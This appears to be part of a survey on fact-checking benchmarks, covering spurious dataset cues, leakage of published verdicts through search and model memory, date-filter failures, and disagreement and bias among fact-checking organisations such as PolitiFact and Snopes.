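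The words that pointed most strongly to unreliable news were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer", while words such as "season", "awards" and "the" pointed to reliable news. A model trained on this data therefore learns to treat Brad Pitt's name as a sign that an article is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues attribute these associations to selection by the fact-checking sites, since most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines about celebrities, while the reliable ones covered more varied subjects.

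They found another shortcut in NELA, a dataset that takes articles directly from news sites and gives each one its site's reliability label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was 96.9% accurate when articles from the same sites appeared in both training and testing. When the test used only sites absent from training, its accuracy fell to an average of 80.4% across five runs, ranging from below 60% to over 90%.

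To find out what the model had learnt, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the sites, so that "reliable" no longer meant anything, and trained it again. It was still 95.0% accurate on familiar sites. It could only have learnt which site had which label, so most of the original 96.9% could also have come from recognising sites. The researchers recommend testing on sources that are absent from the training data, and running a simple word-counting model on every new dataset to see how well it can guess the labels.

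### Forty words and a date

Thibault and colleagues ran a similar check on many datasets. They trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset and compared its macro F1 with that of random guessing, about 50%. Six of the 26 claims datasets failed the check.

The worst case was IFND, a dataset of Indian news, where the 40 words alone were enough for 82%. Its true items come from newspapers and its false ones from fact-checking columns. The word "fact" appears 9,384 times, and 99.8% of those appearances are in false items, presumably because the text included labels such as "fact check". "Viral" is almost as strong a sign of falsehood. GPT-4, without a search engine or any training on IFND, had an F1 of 42%, so a leaderboard would rank it far below a list of 40 words. The CLARITI team avoided the danger of such giveaway words by not adding true articles from news outlets.

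TruthSeeker2023 failed for a different reason. Its authors took about 1,400 claims from PolitiFact and used keywords to find 180,000 related tweets, or nearly 130 per claim. Tweets about the same claim share both their keywords and, usually, their label. As a result, "vaccines" and "michigan" always go with false tweets and "marijuana" and "wealth" with true ones. (Most politicians' names go with false ones.)

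X-Fact and LIAR passed the keyword test, but X-Fact's claim-only result shows that passing rules out little. The test uses only forty words, which can't cover much of a dataset in 25 languages.

Thibault and colleagues also tried to predict the label from the date alone. This worked very well on two sets of tweets, with a macro F1 of 86% on Twitter15 and 96% on Twitter16. In Twitter15, the tweets about false stories came from searches for stories already known to be false, while the real news came from Twitter's general stream, so the two kinds of tweet came from different periods. The score on X-Fact was lower, at 61.5%, but still high enough for them to flag it.

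These shortcuts are more worrying because many claims can't be assessed from their wording alone. Even with a web search, at least 75% of claims were assessable in only five of the 29 datasets the survey's experts examined, and none of the five comes from a fact-checker's archive. A model that reliably guesses the label of a claim that can't be checked, such as one about an unnamed senator, must be using a cue or remembering the published verdict.

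### Whether large language models use the same cues

A chatbot that hasn't been trained on IFND can't have learnt that the word "fact" signals a false claim there. It can still apply general associations from its training text, such as a link between sensational writing and falsehood.

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 16 datasets by reversing cues between the training and test data. For example, false items might be mostly negative in tone and true ones mostly positive in the training data, with the opposite pattern in the test data. When topics were reversed in this way, DeBERTa, another small trained model, became less accurate on 12 of the 16 datasets. Its average accuracy fell from 82% to 73%, and on one dataset it fell from 81% to 35%.

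The effect was much larger when a language model rewrote the texts to plant a cue. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80% to 19% with planted sentiment and to 7% with a planted formal or informal tone. Guessing would get about half right, so the model must have learnt the tone instead of anything about truth. Summarising each text before training and testing raised accuracy with planted sentiment from 19% to 45%, still far below the original 80%.

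Two large language models, Llama 3 and a version of Mistral, performed almost the same with the planted cues as without them. Wan and colleagues conclude that such models are robust to shortcuts. That conclusion seems too strong, because the two models were not trained on the altered data and so had no opportunity to learn the planted cue. Their original accuracies were also only 59% and 54%, which left little room for a drop.

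*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested how well three small open models, again without training on the task, could judge whether news articles were real or fake. GPT-3.5 rewrote the fake articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and the real ones in the style of tabloids. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 59% to 89% before the rewriting and 31% to 41% on the most damaging set of rewrites. On one dataset, the models' confidence stayed near 95% even as their accuracy fell.

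In a separate comparison, sober rewrites did little harm to accuracy, while sensational or emotional ones cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Singh and colleagues caution that the sensational rewrites may be strange text that would confuse a model on any task. That could explain the separate comparison, but it doesn't explain the results below 50% very well, because a confused model should score near 50% on a test with equal numbers of real and fake articles. To fall to 35%, a model has to call real articles fake more often than it calls fake articles fake, as one would expect if it were judging by style.

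The larger models in Lai's test seem to have been influenced more by subject than by style. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 labeled real entertainment news fake clearly more often than real hard news (by 10.1 percentage points for DeepSeek), while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did not. Rewriting the entertainment articles in a hard-news style made little consistent difference. In a sample of the mistakes, Lai found that models treated claims about private life as unverifiable and discounted entertainment journalism as a weaker kind of reporting. Prompting DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news halved its false alarms with no detectable loss of recall, but the same prompt barely helped GPT-5.2.

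Some recent models use these cues, but not all do, and those that do use different ones. The effect on fact-checking benchmarks is less clear. The studies by Lai and by Singh and colleagues used whole articles, which contain far more stylistic cues than a one-sentence claim, and gave the models no outside evidence. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) raises the possibility that models rely on style particularly when they have little context. Repeating X-Fact's control with random snippets would be an easy way to test this on current systems that search the web.

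### Missing countries, languages and subjects

Editorial selection also keeps some subjects and places out of a benchmark almost entirely. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had annotators record the country most relevant to each of AVeriTeC's 4,568 claims:

| Country | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,937 | 42% |
| India | 536 | 12% |
| United Kingdom | 305 | 7% |
| Kenya | 293 | 6% |
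| Nigeria | 280 | 6% |
| South Africa | 191 | 4% |
| Germany | 8 | 0.2% |
| Brazil | 6 | 0.1% |
| Japan | 5 | 0.1% |
| None given | 501 | 11% |

AVeriTeC has more than 35 times as many claims about Kenya as about Germany. It uses only English-language fact checks, and Africa Check, which publishes in English, supplied 15.4% of the claims, slightly more than PolitiFact. The gap comes from this choice of sources, not from how many false things people say in either country. Brazil has so few claims that a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

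Adding languages to a benchmark doesn't automatically fill the gaps in which countries it covers. X-Fact's French claims all come from Africa Check's French site, and its Russian ones from a fact-checker in Kazakhstan. Gupta and Srikumar also left out the news agency AFP, a prominent fact-checker in several languages, because its web pages were hard to process automatically, and a Croatian site because it didn't state its claims and ratings clearly enough.

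These gaps probably make the models look better than they are. Saju and colleagues found that language models were less reliable fact-checkers in underrepresented languages, so a good score in English does not reliably predict performance in other languages.

Datasets cover topics and time periods just as unevenly. Of the 36 claims datasets in the survey by Thibault and colleagues, 16 focus on health, vaccination or COVID-19, and only one focuses on the environment. AVeriTeC covers 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic and an American presidential election dominated the news, so a high score on AVeriTeC is weak evidence that a model can handle claims about a war or a banking crisis.

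### When a cue is knowledge

Some kinds of claim are false more often than others. Posts that promise to cure cancer with a kitchen ingredient are nearly always wrong, so a doctor can reasonably doubt one before looking at the evidence. Journalists use similar hunches to decide what to check, and a model that ignored these patterns would lose useful information.

A model can learn the wrong strength for a cue from a benchmark. In the invented example, the odds that a rumour is false are 9 to 1 in the benchmark but 1 to 3 in the population. Suppose a model finds evidence that is ten times as likely to exist if the rumour is true. Starting from the population's odds, it should estimate about a 3% chance that the rumour is false. If it used the benchmark's odds instead, it would estimate 47%, so fairly good evidence would leave it undecided.

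A model can therefore reasonably use a cue when the cue's weight reflects the claims the model will be used on, and when evidence can still override it. A tool that only suggests posts for a journalist to investigate can rely on genre more freely than one that issues verdicts. Lai recalls that the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the networks confirmed it. Some initial doubt about a celebrity site's scoop was reasonable, but a model that still called the report false after the confirmation would have been relying on genre despite better evidence.

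A cue that comes only from how someone assembled a dataset, like the word "fact" in IFND, has no such defence. Even when a cue is sound, readers can mistake a benchmark score for a measure of how well a model weighs evidence. Publishing a claim-only model's score alongside it would help them see how much of the result requires evidence.

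## Claims whose verdict is already published

A model doesn't need cues in the wording of a claim if it can find or remember the fact-checker's verdict. The worry about this has four steps:

1. A claim enters most of these benchmarks because a fact-checker published a verdict on it.
2. That verdict is on the web, and probably in the text that companies train language models on.
3. A model's score therefore partly measures whether it can find or remember the verdict.
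4. Claims that nobody has checked come without this help, so models should do worse on them.

Step 1 follows from how researchers build the benchmarks. For the other steps, there is fairly strong evidence that models retrieve published verdicts and weaker evidence that they memorize them.

### Looking up the answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They collected 24,611 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024, and used 6,137 of them, drawn from every year, for the main comparison. They told each model the claim and who had made it, and asked it to predict which of the six Truth-O-Meter ratings PolitiFact had given, or to answer "not enough information". The table shows macro F1, which weights the six ratings equally,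 for some of the models.

| Model | Alone | With web search | With summaries of PolitiFact articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

Without search, the nine standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Models trained to reason at length before answering did only slightly better on average. PolitiFact had rated 31% of the claims False, so always answering "False" would have been more accurate than eight of the nine standard models, although its macro F1 would have been only 0.08. (Accuracy here counts "not enough information" as a wrong answer.)

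Search raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and by about 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. The two search versions linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% and 44% of their answers. Fewer than two-thirds of their answers had any links, so about 70% of the answers with links included the page that states the verdict. A good part of the gain probably comes from looking up the verdict, but it is hard to tell how much, because a model can link to an article without relying on it, or rely on it without linking to it.

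Google's models gained nothing from search. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell slightly, and it gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, which suggests that it rarely found the published verdicts that could have helped it.

### Summaries that state the verdict

For the last column, GPT-3.5 wrote a short summary of each PolitiFact article, and the researchers added the verdict at the end. A search program then gave the model the six summaries that best matched the claim. The correct summary was among the six 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to pick out the summary about the claim and copy its rating.

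GPT-4o scored 0.90 on this task, with an accuracy of 86%. That is a little low for a test where the page nearly always contained the answer. Models sometimes answered "not enough information" anyway. Even the best system, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, recognised only 64% of the Pants on Fire claims.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by their access to the right information rather than by how they reason over it. The results are compatible with that, but the experiment can't separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of being given the answer. A fairer test would supply the evidence without the verdict. Deleting the last few words of each summary wouldn't be enough, because the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to include the article's main conclusion in it.

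DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing as practical advice. False claims recur, as Full Fact found with NHS waiting lists, and a chatbot with a good database of fact checks should handle the repeats well. But a score of 0.90 on claims in the database is a poor guide to performance on new ones, and the researchers acknowledge that models may do worse on breaking news.

The researchers also examined the politics of the websites that OpenAI's search models cited. They scored each site from −1 to +1 according to whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter. The citations leaned left, with a peak at PolitiFact's score of −0.3, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, NewsGuard rated almost 99% of the sources generally credible.

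These scores describe a site's audience, not the slant of its articles, so left-leaning citations don't show that the models' verdicts favoured the left. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the citations lean left because of the models, their search tools, or a link between a site's accuracy and its political leaning.

### Newer models without the verdict

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, all later than the tested models' training data. It barred evidence published after the claim, which should exclude the fact check. Half the claims were false or misleading, and most of the other half were corrected versions written by language models.

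With answers sorted into acceptable, unacceptable and uncertain, search raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 62% to 90% and GPT-5.2's from 42% to 77%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 81% to 83%. If the date limit worked, search can help newer models a great deal without giving them the verdict, so step 3 explains at most part of the improvement.

Gemini's 81% without search is less impressive than it looks. On a scale from −1 (unacceptable) to +1 (acceptable), its mean squared error was 0.05 for unacceptable claims and 1.21 for acceptable ones. Most of its mistakes were acceptable claims that it rejected.

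### How much models remember

PolitiFact's archive has been public for years, and much of it was probably in the training data of the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested. The models' low scores without search suggest that they hadn't memorised the ratings. They may still have learned that a claim was debunked, but not whether PolitiFact rated it False or Pants on Fire.

Another way to look for memory is to compare claims from before and after a model's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data ends. The results conflict:

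- Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, found no sudden drop in accuracy for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suggest that OpenAI's later updates may have added newer knowledge.
- *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* found a decline only for true claims, according to a later review of the evidence.
- Rothermel and colleagues found that errors rose after the cut-off for every model they tested, from a mean squared error of about 0.6 to more than 0.8. (Always answering "uncertain" would get at most 1.)

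The rise in the VeriTaS data also appears in claims without images or video, so the growing share of video doesn't explain it. But a similar pattern could appear if claims got steadily harder for some other reason, since the claims after a cut-off are always newer.

In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), He, Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing claims from the same three months. They asked six models to write a fact-checking article from memory about each of 901 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in late 2025. They counted a claim as "contaminated" for a model if the evidence in its article closely matched the evidence in the journalists' article on three similarity measures. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims were contaminated. The researchers then let the models search the web and compared their verdicts on contaminated claims with their verdicts on the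 rest.

Every model did better on the contaminated claims than on the rest. The largest gap in macro F1 was 11 points, for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest macro F1 on the contaminated claims but not on the rest. The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller because most claims aren't contaminated. For accuracy, it equals the contaminated share times the accuracy gap between the two groups. This effect is largest for Qwen3.5, at about 3 points, because 29% of the claims were contaminated and the gap was 10.9 points.

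"Contaminated" is also a slightly misleading word for some of these claims, because a model can refute them without having seen the verdict. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can refute it using the facts that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. Many people would want a fact-checker to apply ordinary knowledge to new claims in this way. Claims like this may also be easier for any system, whether or not it has seen the verdict.

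He et al. tested the models on the 154 claims that weren't contaminated for any of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest macro F1, at 56%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 64%, but always answering "refuted" would have scored 68%.

Memory can also help a model search. The HerO pipeline writes imaginary fact-checking articles and looks for similar documents, so its search depends on what the model puts into those articles. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) examines this kind of search on three benchmarks, where it improved results consistently only when the imaginary documents contained sentences that followed from the benchmark's own evidence. So blocking fact checks from the search results doesn't remove the influence of memory.

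### Claims without counter-evidence

A rumour spread during the pandemic that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before anyone checked it, reliable sources had no reason to report that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers traced the rumour to the idea that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and showed that this was wrong. Their article then became the counter-evidence a search engine could find.

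In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) studied how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. The journalists relied on evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, they needed to know where the claim came from, for example that it misread a particular law or began as satire. A system that searches for the words of the claim may never find this information.

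MultiFC is a dataset that pairs fact-checked claims with Google results. An automatic search found that 70% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims had evidence that came from a fact-checking article or discussed the verdict. The search missed some leaked verdicts, and a manual check of 100 of the remaining claims found leaks in 32 of them. Removing the original fact check doesn't solve the problem, because other fact-checkers cover the same claim and other websites, including Pinterest in one case, repeat the verdict.

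A small language model trained on these results predicted PolitiFact's rating correctly for 59% of claims with leaked evidence and 26% of those without. Glockner and colleagues confirmed the effect by giving the model leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims, though differences between the claims could explain some of the original gap. The model is outdated, and the VeriTaS results suggest that current models do much better than it did when the fact check is unavailable. But VeriTaS can't test step 4 directly, because it starts from claims that fact-checkers had already settled.

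### Keeping the verdict out

AVeriTeC's annotators could use only documents from before the claim, or from before the fact check if they couldn't date the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development split still came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already covered the same claim. Using the earlier article is fair, since anyone researching the claim at the time could have found it, but it replaces research with looking up a verdict. With about 2.7 answers per claim, as many as one claim in six could have an answer from a fact-checking site.

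Search engines are also poor at enforcing such limits. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. They found several causes:

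- Website owners had updated old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article carried a box of links to recent news.
- A page gave the wrong date for its last update.
- A page was revealing because of what it left out, such as a timeline of conflict up to 2025 with no US–Iran war.

A fact-checking system usually reads far fewer than the roughly 100 pages per question in this audit, so it would probably run into fewer leaks. But the same methods are common in fact-checking research, and leaks were more frequent with older cut-off dates. About 46% of pages contained later information with a 2021 cut-off, compared with 27% with a 2025 cut-off. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web instead.

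AVeriTeC points out that its date-ordered splits also guard against memorized verdicts, because a model whose training data ended before the test period could not have seen them. The test claims end in December 2021, while GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023 and GPT-5.2's in August 2025. The safeguard was sensible when the dataset was designed, but it no longer prevents current models from recalling verdicts.

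A search agent can even find the benchmark itself, including its answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents could do this for nearly a quarter of the questions in an older medical test. The paper recommends keeping agents in a closed environment, recording what they read, and using private or newly generated questions.

### LiveFact

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids published verdicts by not using fact-checkers' claims. The researchers plan to renew the benchmark every month. For the first edition, they collected 737 news events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims about these events, split almost evenly between real, fake and ambiguous, and the researchers reviewed the claims.

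Each model judges a claim three times, with evidence from up to three days before the event, up to the day itself, and up to three days after. The evidence consists of page titles, sources and dates. Classification mode scores each answer against the final label, regardless of the evidence available so far. Inference mode scores it against what the evidence supports at that point, so a true claim counts as ambiguous until there is enough evidence to confirm it.

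| Accuracy | Classification: 3 days before | Day of event | 3 days after | Inference: 3 days before | Day of event | 3 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 80% | 82% | 67% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 76% | 77% | 81% | 76% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 69% | 70% | 24% | 67% | 69% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 34% | 34% | 34% | 84% | 36% | 34% |

When the evidence available three days before the event was insufficient, GPT-5.2 usually answered "ambiguous", while Llama 3.3 mostly guessed. A benchmark that supplies all the evidence at once wouldn't show this difference. Always answering "ambiguous" at that stage gives higher accuracy than any of the 18 models tested, but a macro F1 of only 30%, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2.

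Xu and colleagues rank Qwen3-235B first, with an average of 72.4% over both modes and all three dates. GPT-5.2 is less than a point behind. The researchers caution that classification scores from before the event reward lucky guesses. The average includes those scores, so the order at the top doesn't mean much.

They also check for memorised answers by replacing the names in each claim and its evidence with invented ones and seeing whether the model changes its verdict. They tried this check on a model they had deliberately trained on the test answers, and expect it to become more useful as the monthly editions age.

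The drawback of avoiding fact-checkers' claims is that a language model invented the false ones, so they are not rumours that people spread. The true ones are also unusually easy to confirm, because o4-mini wrote them from the news reports that supply the evidence. Fake and ambiguous claims can be hard to tell apart. After three Chinese astronauts were stranded in orbit, o4-mini wrote that a leaked bulletin showed they had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen, which counts as fake. It also wrote that China had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit prime-time television, which counts as ambiguous. A careful reader with only the headlines might well call both unverified.

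## Biased choice of claims and biased rating of claims

People who call fact-checkers biased often don't distinguish selection bias from rating bias. Selection bias is an uneven choice of claims, such as checking one politician's doubtful statements but not another's. Rating bias is giving different verdicts to equally accurate claims. Fact-checkers also sometimes combine several facts into one claim and give it a single verdict. This doesn't necessarily favour anyone, but it makes verdicts harder to interpret and leaves more room for rating bias.

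### Two newsrooms with the same scorecard

Suppose two politicians, Hill and Stone, are equally accurate. Of every 100 claims each makes, 20 are false, 20 are literally true but leave out important context, and 60 are true without qualification. Two newsrooms each check 100 claims by each politician.

The Herald dislikes Hill and looks for Hill's mistakes. It checks 40 false and 60 true claims by Hill, and 20 false and 80 true claims by Stone. It avoids claims that lack context, and all its verdicts are correct.

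The Courier draws its claims at random, and its sample happens to match both politicians' records exactly. The sample includes 20 claims from each politician that are literally accurate but misleading without context. The Courier rates Hill's false because they mislead, and Stone's true because they are accurate. Either standard is defensible, but if the same one is applied to both politicians, 20 of the Courier's 200 verdicts are wrong.

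Both newsrooms report that 40% of Hill's claims and 20% of Stone's are false, so nobody could tell from these percentages which newsroom had chosen claims unfairly and which had rated them unfairly.

If the archives were turned into a benchmark, a model that judged every claim correctly would score 100% on the Herald's archive, but Hill's name would be a cue to a claim's rating, like Brad Pitt's in the celebrity news data. Someone who knew both politicians' real records could correct for this by giving Hill's false claims less weight. On the Courier's archive, the same model would score only 90%, while a model that reproduced the newsroom's biased ratings would score 100%. Reweighting can't fix wrong ratings, so someone would have to check the claims again.

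### Three facts, one rating

In 2019 PolitiFact checked a statement by Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, that millions of Americans need mental healthcare, that Iowa has only 64 public mental healthcare beds, and that the numbers are similar across the country. PolitiFact rated the whole statement Mostly True.

Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, checked each part of the statement against the figures in PolitiFact's own article. About 11.2 million adults were living with serious mental illness in 2017, so the part about millions is true. Iowa has 64 beds or somewhat more, depending on how one counts. But Iowa has two beds per 100,000 people and the country as a whole has 11.7, so the two are hardly similar. On a benchmark with two labels, the statement would probably count as true, and a model that objected to the comparison between states would be marked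 wrong. Under AVeriTeC's rules, one wrong part can make a whole claim count as false, so the statement might well get the opposite label.

Bundles like this are common. Nieminen and Sankari randomly sampled 66 of PolitiFact's national fact checks from each year between 2007 and 2019. They excluded 12 that were only about whether a politician had changed position. Of the other 846, 279 (33%) put more than one claim under a single rating. That figure is somewhat too high because it includes statements that PolitiFact quoted in several parts but rated on only one, though it also leaves out bundles in which every part was true.

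Nieminen and Sankari worry that readers who see only the headline will apply the rating to each part of a bundled claim, though they know of no study that tests this. A benchmark has this problem even if readers don't, because it attaches one label to the whole sentence. Nieminen and Sankari didn't check whether bundling also hides rating bias, which could happen if a fact-checker let the true part decide the verdict for one party and the false part decide it for the other.

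### Uscinski and Butler against Amazeen

The academic dispute over these practices began when Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, criticized the methods of fact-checkers in general. They objected to bundling and to verdicts on events that hadn't happened yet. They also argued that fact-checkers pick claims unsystematically, so the ratings may make politicians look more or less honest than they are, and that the rating scales leave too much to personal judgment. They thought these methods reflected a naive belief that political facts are unambiguous, so that anyone who disagrees with the fact-checker must be wrong or lying.

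Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics made the kind of selection error they complained about, because they took examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also objected that they relied on anecdotes where they needed counts, and presented a study in which fact-checkers who examined the same claims mostly agreed, which would be surprising if their verdicts were arbitrary.

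Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that this agreement "could as easily be explained by fact checkers' political biases" as by their shared access to the truth.

Most of these premises can be tested separately. The premise about bundling holds up, and Nieminen and Sankari's random sample also provides the counts Amazeen asked for.

The premise about predictions holds for a minority of fact checks. In the same sample, Nieminen and Sankari considered the claims in 92 of 846 fact checks (11%) uncheckable, including predictions, opinions and vague statements. For example, PolitiFact gave a rating of Mostly True to Mitt Romney's 2012 claim that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain. Experts found this plausible, but nobody could know in 2012 whether it would come true. Donald Trump's claim that he had been tougher on Russia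 than Barack Obama is less clearly uncheckable. No agreed measure of toughness exists, but a reviewer of the study pointed out that fact-checkers often make reasoned judgments without one. The two coders agreed only moderately about which claims were uncheckable (0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so 11% is a rough figure. Dataset authors can lower the share by dropping predictions and opinions, as AVeriTeC's did.

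Amazeen defended the selection of claims by replying that fact-checkers want to inform people about public claims, not to establish who lies most. This is a good defence of the journalism, but it doesn't justify a benchmark author's treating the archive as a sample of what politicians say, and Uscinski and Butler are right on that point.

The remaining premise is about personal judgment. PolitiFact rated True a claim by Nancy Pelosi that the House of Representatives had never sued a sitting president, although it noted that the claim understated past clashes between the House and presidents. It rated Mostly True a claim by Trump that murders in American cities had risen by the most in 45 years, because he left out the long decline before the rise. Under PolitiFact's definitions, the choice between these ratings depends on whether the missing detail is "significant". Nieminen and Sankari found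 no blatant inconsistency between fact checks, but they couldn't say whether these two were consistent. Comparing two organisations' ratings of the same claim is a better test.

### Agreement on campaign advertisements

Amazeen's research on consistency used television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives figures for advertisements in the same two campaigns. At least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker had examined each of 150 claims. They agreed on 95% to 100% of them, depending on which fact-checkers were compared, which works out to about three disagreements.

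This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because, according to Poynter (2017), Amazeen counted all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so a rating of One Pinocchio matched a rating of Pants on Fire. Amazeen's reason was that the two scales didn't correspond well, and One Pinocchio didn't consistently mean Mostly True. That reason gives some support to Uscinski and Butler's complaint about the scales.

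Agreement is also high partly because most checked claims are inaccurate. If two organisations each called a random 95% of claims inaccurate, they would still agree on about 90% of them. To interpret a high percentage, researchers therefore need to correct for chance, for example with Cohen's kappa, or compare ratings on a set that includes a good number of true claims.

### One conflict in 749, or 193

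Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, made a much larger comparison. They collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, 22,349 in all, published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the wording of the claims and found a PolitiFact counterpart for 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%. In 521 of these cases (69.6%) the ratings were identical. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

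| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a rating that PolitiFact doesn't have, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The articles focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes rated the claim Unproven and PolitiFact rated it False | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The single contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which Ben Carson, a Republican politician, wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. The claim under review was that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" meant immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False. This illustrates Uscinski and Butler's point that the right context for a claim can be open to dispute.

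Snopes and PolitiFact contradicted each other in only one of 749 pairs of ratings, which is good evidence that they rarely tell the public opposite things. But that figure understates how often their ratings differ, which matters to anyone using them as labels. When Lee and colleagues merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, 193 of the 749 pairs (25.8%) still didn't match. Many of these involve ratings such as Miscaptioned, which fit neither merged group.

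The researchers also read only the pairs that disagreed. Their program had matched a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot with a claim that only one did, and 56 other disagreements came from similar mismatches. The 521 agreeing pairs probably include mismatches too, because most claims in both archives are false, so two different claims will often get the same rating by chance.

The two newsrooms did not always work independently. In April 2021, Snopes checked a claim that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated against COVID-19 days before a heart attack, and rated it Unproven. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False in an article that cited Snopes. The verdicts differed in this case, but when one fact-checker has read the other's article, matching verdicts are weaker evidence than they would be if the two had investigated separately.

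### The middle of the scale

Lim (2018) found much less agreement in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, which compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Poynter reports that a preliminary version covered 1,135 fact checks from PolitiFact and 240 from the Post, but only about 71 dealt with the same or comparable claims, which is 6% of PolitiFact's output and 30% of the Post's. The abstract of that version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for the shared claims and calls this much lower than social scientists accept when two people code the same material.

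The preliminary version also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings, and this made headlines. Poynter pointed out that on a five-step scale, neither organisation had called a claim true that the other called false. The opposite ratings appeared only after Lim had split each scale into two halves. Four of them were claims that PolitiFact rated Mostly False and the Post gave two Pinocchios, which are neighbouring ratings on either side of the split.

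Poynter is right that this doesn't make the fact-checkers incompetent. But many dataset authors cut the scale in half this way, so the 14 cases affect their labels. About one in five shared claims would get a different label depending on which newsroom's rating was used. In the published version, Lim concluded that the two fact-checkers did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, and much worse on claims rated Half True or Mostly False.

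Which claims fact-checkers choose and how they rate them may also depend on the topic. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser in which PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org agreed about whether climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed claims about the influence of racism.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two organisations on Trump's statements as president. They took the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse and found 397 of them (77.4%) in the Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading statements by Trump. This overlap is far higher than Lim's, mainly because the Post was trying to record every false statement Trump made. They searched only from PolitiFact to the Post. If each match corresponds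 to one entry, PolitiFact had checked just 1.3% of the statements in the Post's database.

Across the 109 statements whose degree of falsehood could be compared, the correlation between PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter ratings and the Washington Post's Pinocchios was 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two organisations nearly always agreed on Pants on Fire claims, but the number of Pinocchios given to claims PolitiFact rated Half True was more or less random. The Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's boast of having won awards on environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land. The correlation probably understates how well the two agree in general, because the comparison left out plainly true statements, on which they might easily agree.

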